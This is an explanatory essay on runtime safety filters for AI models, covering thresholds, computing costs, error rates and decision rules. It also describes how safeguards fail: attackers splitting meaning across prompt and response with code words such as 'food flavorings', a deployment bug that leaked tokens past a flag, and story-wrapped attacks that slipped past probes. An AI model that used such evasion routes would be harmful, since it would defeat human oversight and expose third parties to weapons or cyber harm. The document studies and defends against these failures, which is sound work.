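# Who sets the threshold of an AI safety filter that also saves computing cost

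## What a runtime safety filter does and where its threshold sits

A runtime safety filter is an automatic check that runs beside an AI model while people use it. It scores each request, each response or both for signs of harm, and it acts when the score passes a set value, the threshold. Many of these filters are language models smaller than the model they guard. AI companies use their strictest filters for a few subjects, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Cloud providers also offer milder ones for hate speech, harassment and sexual content.

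The filter is one safeguard among several. For Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists training that makes the model refuse, classifiers around the model, and detection of misuse after the fact. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds controls on who gets access. Unlike the other safeguards, the filter is governed by a single adjustable number, the threshold, which also affects the cost of computing. A request on which the filter acts may get no answer, a shorter answer, an answer from a cheaper model, or a more expensive inspection. The party that sets the threshold usually pays the computing bill or keeps the saving. Most of the errors affect other people: users whose harmless requests the filter stops, and outsiders who could be hurt by a request it misses. This raises the question of who should set the threshold and who should be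 able to check it.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question about chemistry. The system first checks the input. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock runs the checks for each policy in parallel. If one of them intervenes, the user receives a prewritten message and the system discards the model's inference, the computation behind an answer.

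If the request passes, the model starts to write. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing. A system can check the output when the response is complete or while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a system that checks during writing. After each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. Once the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the output and stops the stream. The classifier has seen only part of the response at that point, and the system cannot undo a stop, so a single score above the threshold is enough to end a long answer.

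A stray spike in the score could end a harmless answer this way, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a later classifier on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens. They also replaced the separate input and output checks with a single check that scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens together with the prompt. Attackers had beaten the separate checks by splitting the meaning between the prompt and the response. For example, they told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output looked harmless on its own.

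A filter first scores content and then acts on the score, and either step can fail. In the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers on every question. The team then found a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content.

### Four actions and their cost

A *block* before any output is the cheapest action a filter can take, because the main model writes nothing and the provider pays only for the check and perhaps for processing the prompt. AWS passes the saving on to its customers, who pay only for the guardrail when the filter blocks an input, but for both the guardrail and the model when it blocks a response.

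An *early stop* ends a response partway, so it saves only the tokens not yet generated. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the customer pays for the input and the output already streamed, and should discard the partial response.

With *fallback*, a less capable and usually cheaper model answers the flagged request, so the user still gets a reply and the provider spends less on it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how biology questions that trigger Claude Fable 5's filter go to Claude Opus 5. For customers who have switched on Anthropic's server-side fallback, one flagged request can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without running the requested model.

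*Escalation* sends a suspicious case to a further check that uses more computing. It saves computing only compared with running that check on everything. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe scores all traffic. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and adds almost no computing. During a month of shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

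The filter also uses computing power whether or not it intervenes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of 23.7% for the 2025 system and about 1% for its successor. A filter saves money overall only if its interventions save more than this overhead costs.

### The model's own refusal

A chatbot can also decline a request without any filter, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The model writes this kind of refusal itself. To a user, it may look the same as a filter's block, but software can tell them apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while an intervention by a classifier arrives with a special stop code. Google's *Safety and content filters* makes the same distinction for Gemini. Its filters form a barrier around the model and "don't directly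 influence the model's behavior", and the model receives no feedback when a filter blocks a response.

A model trained to refuse has no threshold setting like a filter's. To change what it refuses, a developer has to retrain it or change its instructions, and the compute-intensive model still has to run to refuse a request. The boundary between what it answers and what it refuses can still vary between users. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

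How much a filter adds depends on how good the model's trained refusal already is. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, that sought chemical-weapons information. The model blocked 14% of them with training alone and 95% with the filters. This was a hard test, because the team had kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training. Trained refusal has improved since then. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' tests differ too much to rank the methods, but trained refusal probably now leaves a smaller share of jailbreaks for a filter to catch, though OpenAI has kept its classifiers.

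### Scores and the two kinds of error

In an example from Google's documentation, the developer's instructions told Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, and the prompt asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Google's filter scored the response 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, on scales from 0 to 1. Google labels both scores "medium". The developer had set the filter to block anything rated "low" or above, so it blocked the response. If the developer had chosen to block only "high", the filter would have let the same response through.

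Most people would call that block a *false positive*, a benign request that the filter acts on. A *false negative* is a harmful request that the filter lets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The pair of error rates at a given threshold is the filter's *operating point*.

A filter can do well on average and still do badly at the threshold where a company would run it. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of text classifiers, one safety classifier caught 40.0% of the harmful text at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign text. When it reasoned before answering, it caught 13.8%, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy.

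Improving a filter, unlike moving its threshold, can also reduce both errors together. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested in their bug bounty refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. New thresholds account for part of the drop, but the team also expanded the training data and the list of permitted subjects, and narrowed the filter to chemical weapons. A fall in refusals by itself is therefore weak evidence that a threshold was loosened.

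Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for probably benign requests that the company sets its filters to catch so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

A filter's published error rate also depends on who defines an error. In its account of the biology filter, Anthropic defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, which includes dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). If a vaccine researcher's virology question sets off the filter, it is a false positive by the definition above, because the purpose is benign, but a correct detection by Anthropic's. A company could therefore lower its published error rate just by widening the stated scope.

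The *firing rate* is the share of all traffic on which the filter acts, rightly or wrongly. It is easier to measure than either error rate, because nobody has to judge which requests were harmful, but it is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, which is a firing rate. Anthropic, in its public summary of the same work, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful queries are very rare.

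A firing rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) flags a whole trace, the record of one long interaction with an AI agent, as soon as any chunk of it crosses the threshold. Its test traces average about 19 scored chunks. If a filter wrongly flags one benign chunk in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag nearly 2% of benign sessions of that length. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, which would lower that figure, but a rate per request can still greatly understate how often a filter fires for someone who works with an agent all day.

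### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The following counts are invented. A service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter scores each from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged | Firing rate, per request | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 0.03% | 23% |
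| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.21% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 20,000 | 2.01% | 0.5% |

At 0.6 the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and leaves 99.8% of the benign ones alone, which sounds excellent. Yet 2,000 of its 2,090 flags are wrong. Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so a tiny fraction of them swamps nearly all of the harmful ones. In general, let p be the share of traffic that is harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of benign requests that it flags. Then

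share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The quantity on the left is the filter's precision. When p is very small, precision stays low unless f is very small too.

As the threshold falls, the filter also flags more benign requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 30 more harmful requests and flags 1,800 more benign ones, or 60 benign requests for each harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches only 8 more harmful requests and flags another 18,000 benign ones, or 2,250 for each. That could still be worth it if missing a harmful request is bad enough compared with flagging a benign one.

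Measurements on actual detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depended on the type of harmless traffic. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against difficult ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, cautions for the same reason against judging a filter by its precision on a test set that is half harmful.

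The share of harmful queries depends on what the filter looks for. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), citing work from 2023 and 2024, puts malicious queries of all kinds at roughly 8% of real use. Even at that rate, a filter that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones is wrong in 56% of its flags. The share of malicious queries about weapons is likely to be far lower. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged 0.05% of queries, including false positives, so the harmful queries it caught were at most 1 in 2,000 of all queries.

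Because harmful requests are rare, the computing savings from a fallback filter can come mostly from benign ones. Suppose the filter in the table uses fallback, and that harmful and benign requests cost about the same to answer. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 sends 19,838 more requests to the cheaper model, and 19,800 of them are benign. This improves safety a little and saves the provider a good deal more computing, so an outsider who knows only the firing rate cannot tell whether the provider wanted safety or savings. With escalation, every extra flag costs money, so a provider trying to save money has a reason to raise the threshold and miss more harm.

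Sometimes the AI company's customers set the threshold. Google lets its business customers choose the thresholds of its configurable filters, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Errors can also hurt the provider as well as users. *Reasoning's Razor* points out that wrongly blocked users may leave, and the resulting loss of revenue gives a provider some reason to keep false positives down. That incentive doesn't help the victim of a cyberattack that the filter missed, who may not be a customer.

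## Working out whether a filter adds or saves computing cost

Four quantities decide whether a filter's savings exceed its overhead. Let g be the average cost of generating an answer with the main model, c the cost of running the filter on one request, and b the firing rate per request. Let f be the cost of whatever replaces the answer (a cost here, not the error rate that f stood for earlier). For a block, f is zero. For a fallback, it is the cost of the cheaper model's answer. The main model answers the fraction 1 − b of requests that pass, so the expected cost of a request is

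c + (1 − b)g + bf.

Without the filter it would be g. The filter therefore saves money only when

c < b(g − f),

and it breaks even at a firing rate of c / (g − f). The table gives that rate for a few combinations.

| Filter's cost, as a share of g | Block | Fallback at half the cost of g | Fallback at three quarters of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 23.7% | 23.7% | 47.4% | 94.8% |
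| 50% | 50% | 100% | impossible |

A firing rate cannot exceed 100%, so a filter that costs more than g − f loses money at any threshold.

### What the filter itself costs

The table's 23.7% overhead for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers is estimated from prices rather than measured directly. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced both the classifiers and the guarded model at Anthropic's list prices. For simplicity, they assumed that the classifiers check each finished answer once. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it does for Claude Fable 5, the result implies that the classifier model cost a little over a quarter as much per token as the model it guarded. Most of the overhead came from a second, smaller model reading the same long input.

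A blocking filter with that overhead would have to stop nearly a quarter of all requests to save as much computing as it uses. The 2025 system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, so blocking saved at most about a sixtieth of the computing the filter used.

The probe-based 2026 system comes much closer to saving as much computing as it uses. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The percentage depends on the model being guarded, so the same amount of filtering would add about 5% to a model that needs a fifth as much computing. At 1% overhead, refusing queries at the published rate of 0.05% saves a twentieth of the computing the filter uses. That rate is per query, so it can go into the formula unchanged.

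Cunningham and colleagues also compared the computing overhead of four generations of the design. With the older pair of classifiers set at 100, a single classifier reading prompt and response together came to 150, a two-stage version to 27.8 and the final system to 3.5. Better engineering thus cut the overhead more than fortyfold from its peak. All four generations refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, so blocking could save only a negligible amount of computing.

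Other filters range from needing almost no extra computation to needing more than the answer itself. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes on a 32-billion-parameter model with separate classifiers that read the text. One text classifier needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a probe, for slightly better detection. The probe needs so little only when it reuses activations from the model that is already generating the answer. If the provider has to run the conversation through another model to get them, most of the advantage disappears.

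Filters that write out their reasoning use a lot of compute. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a reasoning filter handled 1.51 examples a second, compared with 15.02 for a version without reasoning on the same kind of chip. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a 1% overhead to 10%, and the break-even firing rate would also rise tenfold. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on open models and found the largest overhead in methods that process a request over several rounds. A simple rule check on the input added very little. If a defence makes the main model do the whole job a second time, c is at least as large as g, so the defence cannot save compute at any firing rate.

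### Why a session rate does not fit the formula

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's filters trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the software vendor Upstash lists Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25. The fallback model's cost, f, is therefore about half of Fable 5's cost, g, and with a 1% overhead the break-even rate is 2%. At these prices, a filter that flagged 5% of requests would save more than it added, but Anthropic's figure is an upper bound and counts sessions rather than requests, so it doesn't show whether the filters reach the break-even rate.

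But a session is flagged if the filter fires on just one of its requests. Suppose every session has 20 requests and exactly 5% of sessions are flagged. If the filter catches one request in each flagged session and the user then returns to Fable 5, b is 0.25%, and the filter adds cost. In Anthropic's own apps, however, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the switch comes at a random point, Opus answers about 2.6% of all requests, slightly more than the break-even rate. If it comes at the first request, Opus answers 5%. The published figure could therefore mean either a net cost of about 0.9% of g per request or a net saving of 1.5%.

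The share of computing that moves to the cheaper model can also exceed 5%, because long sessions cost more and give the filter more chances to fire. If flagged sessions cost four times the average, they account for up to 20% of the bill. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects on similar grounds that a 5% session rate means different things for question and answer and for an eight-hour autonomous job. The formula should use the share of the main model's computing cost that the filter diverts, which equals the firing rate per request only if flagged requests cost about as much as the rest.

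That share varies widely with the traffic. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At launch, it fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. The filter could therefore cut a biology company's computing bill by a quarter or more, while for someone drafting novels it would add to the bill and save almost nothing.

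The other two inputs are also uncertain. The 1% overhead is for a filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's filters also cover cyberattacks and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), so their overhead may be higher. The half-price assumption may understate the fallback's computing cost. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its earlier models at coding, so Opus may need more tokens for the same job. If it needs 50% more, f rises to three quarters of g and the break-even rate doubles to 4%.

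### Costs that come with each firing

The simple formula assumes that each time the filter fires, it avoids all of g and causes no extra work, but usually neither is true. If u is the average cost of the wasted and extra work per firing, the break-even rate becomes c / (g − f − u).

Some of that waste is computing the main model does before the filter acts. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, with output tokens at five times the price of input tokens, reading the input makes up about 86% of the cost of an answer. A filter that blocks after the main model has read the input can save only the other 14%. At a 1% overhead, this raises the break-even firing rate from 1% to about 7%, or to about 15% if the filter stops the answer halfway through. Caching, which lets a model reuse its earlier processing of the same text, makes reading the input much cheaper and weakens this effect.

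A probe can't stop a request before the main model runs, because it needs that model's activations. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), a probe on a 32-billion-parameter model took slightly longer to stop a request than a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier, which could reject the request before the large model read it. But attacks are rare, and the separate classifier's running time on benign requests adds up. The probe's delay therefore matters little unless the filter stops requests often.

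Running the filter in parallel with generation hides its delay but does not reduce the computation it needs. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) did this for a system that computes on encrypted text. The filters did not slow the main model's answer, but they used computation and memory on a second processor. When one of the filters shared the main model's hardware instead, the system could handle only 8 requests at a time rather than 16. For a provider whose machines are full, that nearly doubles the cost of a request. A parallel input check also finishes after the main model has started, so the model's work on a blocked request is wasted. Checking the input first avoids this waste but makes every user wait for the check.

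#### Rebuilding the cache

A fallback in the middle of a long conversation can cost more than the answer it replaces. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so the second model has to process the earlier conversation from scratch. Queries in Upstash's own benchmark used 80,000 to 140,000 tokens, of which only 1,000 to 3,000 were output. Upstash puts the price of cached input at a tenth of the normal price.

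In a conversation with 100,000 cached tokens, a 2,000-token answer from Fable 5 costs 20 cents, half for the cached input and half for the output. Switching to Opus 4.8 raises the cost of that answer to 55 cents, nearly three times as much, because the cache is empty and the input alone costs 50 cents at full price. Each later turn costs about 10 cents on Opus and 20 on Fable 5, ignoring the text that each turn adds, so the switch takes four more turns to pay for itself. These figures are customer prices, but their ratios are probably a fair guide to the provider's costs. Anthropic refunds customers for the extra caching charge in most cases, so it bears the cost of the extra computing.

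A fallback that starts early in a conversation or lasts for many turns is therefore much more likely to save money than one that diverts a single late answer. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping later turns on the fallback model is that this avoids paying for attempts the filter would predictably decline again.

#### Users who try again

A block saves nothing if the user rewords the request and gets through, because the provider then pays for the answer and a second check. If half of all blocked requests are reworded and get through, a blocking filter with a 1% overhead must block about 2% of requests to break even, instead of 1%. If nine in ten get through, it must block 11%. No retry rate has been published to show which case is closer, but most flagged requests are harmless, and the people who sent them have good reason to try again. Anthropic's help page suggests editing the message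 before retrying. It also warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 may set off the filter again while the original request is still in the conversation.

Retries inflate the firing rate too. Someone who tries five times and gives up produces five blocks, but the filter has saved the computing cost of at most one answer. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker worked on a task for up to 400 turns, rewinding or restarting whenever the filter blocked it. A provider that entered all those blocks in the formula would count savings on requests that were made only because the filter had blocked earlier ones.

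### Long agent runs

An AI agent may make dozens or hundreds of model calls for one task, and a single block can cancel all the calls that would have followed. Suppose a task takes 100 calls of equal cost, the filter adds 1% to the cost of each call, and a block ends the task. A block at a random point avoids about 50 calls instead of one, so the break-even firing rate falls from 1% per call to about 0.02%. A rate of 0.05% would save about 1.5% of the bill after paying for the filter. In practice, later calls tend to cost more because the agent sends the growing record of its work each time, so an early block saves even more.

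All of this assumes that the user abandons the task. If the user starts again from the beginning, the provider has to repeat the work done before the stop, so a block halfway through adds half a run of computing. Anthropic's fallback can limit this repetition, since the second model can often continue from the partial response without repeating searches and other tool calls that Anthropic's servers have already completed. Whether filtering agents saves computing therefore depends heavily on what happens after the stop, which a filter's firing rate does not measure.

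The filter also has to run more often. The filter in *StepGuard* (2026) averaged 4.22 checks per task at about 0.6 seconds each, which together took 7.24% of total task time. If time is a reasonable proxy for computing cost, that filter would have to stop roughly 8% of tasks at the very start to save as much as it adds. Few agents doing ordinary work are likely to attempt something harmful that often, though a filter with a wide safety margin could stop 8% of tasks through false positives.

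### When the saving can influence the threshold

The break-even rate shows whether a filter pays for itself. But a provider choosing a threshold has usually already decided to run the filter for safety reasons, so it pays c wherever it sets the threshold, unless more flags mean more expensive second checks. By lowering the threshold, it gains the increase in b multiplied by g − f − u. The provider can therefore have a financial reason to make the filter stricter even if the filter loses money overall.

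For a narrow filter that blocks 0.05% of requests, saving computing cost is a negligible reason to block more. Doubling the firing rate would save at most another 0.05% of the main model's computing bill, or $500,000 on a bill of $1 billion, even if no user retried. Losing a few business customers to false positives could easily cost more.

A broad filter with a cheap fallback can save enough to influence a decision. If a lower threshold raises the diverted share of computing from 1% to 5%, and the fallback costs half as much as the main model, the provider saves 2% of its computing bill, before the cost of cache rebuilding and retries. On the same $1 billion bill, that is $20 million. The incentive is greater when capacity is short, because each diverted request frees room on the main model for another customer. Anthropic was in roughly this position when it launched Fable 5. It planned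 to remove the model from its subscription plans after June 22 and restore it once it had enough capacity.

The size of this incentive does not show that anyone acted on it. Anthropic said it tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and the launch figures are too coarse to show whether the filters saved any computing. An auditor would need to know what share of Fable 5's computing the filters diverted before and after each threshold change, and how much of it returned to the model as retries.

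## Choosing the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error

The effect of a computing saving on the threshold depends on what else the setter stands to lose. Saving ten cents of computing will hardly influence a provider that loses customers over wrong blocks, but it may be reason enough to block for a provider that loses almost nothing. Decision theory gives an exact rule for this trade-off.

### Deriving the rule

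Suppose the filter has just scored a request, and let p be the probability that a request with that score is harmful (earlier, p stood for the share of all traffic that is harmful). Let H be the setter's loss in dollars if the system answers a harmful request, and F the setter's loss in dollars if it blocks a benign one. Let m be what the setter earns by answering, which is the price of the answer minus its computing cost, g. A user on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for an answer, so in that case m = −g.

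If the system answers, the setter earns m and loses H with probability p, so the expected result is m − pH. If the system blocks, the setter earns nothing and loses F with probability 1 − p, so the expected result is −(1 − p)F. Blocking is better when

−(1 − p)F > m − pH.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(F + H) > F + m, and so

p > (F + m) / (F + H).

When m is zero, this is the textbook threshold, F / (F + H). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general formula in which each combination of decision and truth has its own loss. The rule with m is a special case of it.

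If F is $2, H is $10,000 and m is zero, the threshold is a probability of 0.02%, so the filter should block a request even if only one in 5,000 requests with the same score is harmful. The low precision of most filters therefore doesn't by itself show that their thresholds are badly set. In the invented example of a million requests, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 flagged 60 more benign requests for each extra harmful one, and lowering it again to 0.3 flagged 2,250. With these losses, the setter should accept up to 5,000 extra benign flags per harmful one, so both steps are worth taking. If H were $1,000, the limit would be 500 and the setter should stop at 0.6.

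The right threshold also depends on the stakes. In Elkan's example of a bank checking card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. For the same reason, a filter for weapons questions needs a much lower probability threshold than a filter for insults.

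### When the computing saving matters

The table sets m at $0.10, the cost of an answer with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at Claude Fable 5's list prices. It compares a setter who bears the full loss from both kinds of error with one who bears a tenth of the loss from a wrong block and a hundredth of the harm from wrongly letting a request through. All the losses are invented.

| F | H | m | Threshold for p | Effect of m |
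|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10,000 | 0 | 0.020% | none |
| $2 | $10,000 | −$0.10 | 0.019% | 5% lower |
| $2 | $10,000 | +$0.10 | 0.021% | 5% higher |
| $0.20 | $100 | 0 | 0.20% | none |
| $0.20 | $100 | −$0.10 | 0.10% | 50% lower |
| $0.20 | $100 | +$0.10 | 0.30% | 50% higher |
| $0.20 | $100 | −$0.20 | 0% | blocks everything |

The computing saving m lowers the threshold by a fraction m/F, whatever the size of the harm H. The saving therefore matters when it is comparable with F, the setter's own loss from a wrong block. When the two are equal, the threshold is zero and the setter does best by blocking every request. Elkan treats such cases as unreasonable, since a wrong decision should always lead to a greater loss than a right one. But a provider with a flat-fee service and few cancellations could be in this position.

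The sign of m also affects which threshold the setter prefers. A provider that charges by the token and profits on each answer has a positive m, so it benefits from a higher threshold, which misses more harm. If the filter uses a cheaper fallback model, m is the difference between what the setter earns on the main model's answer and on the fallback's.

The threshold can be too lenient even with a saving. The setter who feels little of either loss starts at 0.20%, ten times as lenient as the setter who feels both in full, because it ignores more of the harm than of the inconvenience. The saving lowers its threshold to 0.10%, which is still five times too lenient. Whose losses are counted in F, H and m can therefore matter more than the computing bill.

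Falling back to a cheaper model instead of blocking changes F as well as m. Suppose the cheaper model costs half as much to run and cannot give the harmful answer, and that a weaker reply costs a benign user $0.20, where a block would have cost $2. With H still at $10,000, the threshold falls from 0.02% to 0.002% because a wrong action does less damage. The saving of $0.05 then lowers it by another quarter. A strict threshold on a fallback filter can therefore have a good explanation apart from the saving, but it is also more sensitive to computing costs than it would be if the filter blocked requests.

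Whoever sets the threshold has to measure all these quantities from the same starting point. If F already includes the revenue lost on a blocked answer, adding the price through m counts that revenue twice. Elkan found this kind of inconsistency in a published dataset on bank loans. The dataset's cost table included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal.

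### Why the losses are hard to know

Few people who set a threshold could fill in the formula with confidence. Provost and Fawcett observe in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that people who build classifiers rarely know precisely how much harm each kind of error does or what share of cases are positive, and that both can change while the system is running. Their example is fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes every month.

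F is easier to estimate than H. A provider can compare how often wrongly blocked users cancel with how often similar unblocked users do, although this measures only the provider's share of the loss. A provider has much less data for estimating H, because it has had hardly any disasters to average over and most harmful answers probably have no consequences.

H also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. The scale would rate a jailbreak as more severe if the model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, than if it found the flaw today, when the attacker gains nothing because every scanner already detects it. H can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the filter and the model stay the same.

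When H is much larger than F, the threshold is roughly F/H, so guessing H ten times too low makes the threshold ten times too high. Suppose the setter thinks there is a 90% chance that H is $1,000 and a 10% chance that it is $100,000. The average value of H is then $10,900, and with F at $2 the right threshold is 0.018%. A setter who used only the more likely figure would choose 0.2%, eleven times as high.

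This is a reasonable argument for a safety margin like Anthropic's, but a margin can also hide other motives. In the table, the saving halves the threshold of the setter who feels little of either loss. That setter would have reached the same threshold by ignoring the saving and assuming that harm costs $200 instead of $100. An outsider who sees only the threshold cannot tell which reasoning produced it, so a setter who wants others to trust a margin needs to state the losses it is based on.

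### Fixing an error rate instead

Many setters avoid estimating H and F by limiting one error rate and minimizing the other, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. A filter's setter would decide what false-positive rate is tolerable, then choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, notes that this approach avoids two drawbacks of the cost-based rule, which requires known costs and doesn't guarantee a limit on either error rate.

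Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds in roughly this way, tuning their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Strictly, this fixes the firing rate, not the false-positive rate.

A threshold that meets the target on a sample may miss it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false positive rate within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the actual false positive rate within 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

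Their remedy is to hold back some benign examples from training, sort them by score and place the threshold at a rank high enough that the true rate will probably stay under the cap. The strictest choice is the highest score in the sample. With n examples and a cap of α, this leaves a chance of at most (1 − α)^n that the true rate exceeds the cap. Keeping that chance below 5% requires at least 59 benign examples for a cap of 5%, and 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%. The examples also have to be independent, so thousands of chunks from a few long agent sessions would not be enough.

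Someone setting the threshold who worries more about missed harm can reverse the method and fix a minimum detection rate. Tong and colleagues give cancer diagnosis as an example where the error to cap is missing the illness. Cunningham and colleagues used a looser version for the low-compute first stage of a two-stage check, setting its threshold to catch "the vast majority" of examples from their internal attack tests.

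Detection targets are weak because attackers don't resemble a fixed sample. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. At one threshold, the probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts but 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide the request in a story. A setter who had promised 90% detection based on the short prompts would have been badly wrong about the disguised ones.

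Each fixed rate also restrains a different incentive. A cap on false positives stops a provider from lowering the threshold to save computing, but a provider that profits from every answer can still raise it and miss more harm. A minimum detection rate prevents that but still lets the provider block too much, since a filter that blocks everything meets the minimum. Committing to both rates prevents both problems if some threshold satisfies both. If none does, the provider needs a better classifier.

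#### Weighting the errors

Kramár and colleagues took a middle course between fixed rates and explicit losses. To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted sum of error rates that counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This may look as if they cared little about attacks, but the weights also reflect how rare attacks are. If s is the share of requests that are attacks, the expected loss per request from errors is

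(1 − s) × F × false-positive rate + s × H × miss rate.

A weighting of ten to one means that (1 − s)F is ten times sH. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting implies that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag.

The team first used a weighting of fifty to one, which on the same assumption makes a missed attack only 200 times as bad. They changed it because the filters missed far too much. For the selected type of probe, the change cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false positives on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the new weights may also have led the team to pick a different trained copy of the probe. The team evidently chose the weights by looking at the resulting error rates, not by independently estimating harm. They also tried hard limits on false positives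 but gave them up because the results jumped around the limit.

When Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers, they gave false positives on security questions that resemble attacks one twenty-fifth of the weight of other false positives. In terms of the rule, they assigned security professionals a much smaller F than other users.

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost-based rule requires the probability that a request is harmful, but a filter's score is often a poor estimate of it. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful.

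*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the calibration of six general-purpose language models and four guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe content. The test used about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.205, compared with 0.13 for the guard models on tests that did not overlap with the guard models' training data.

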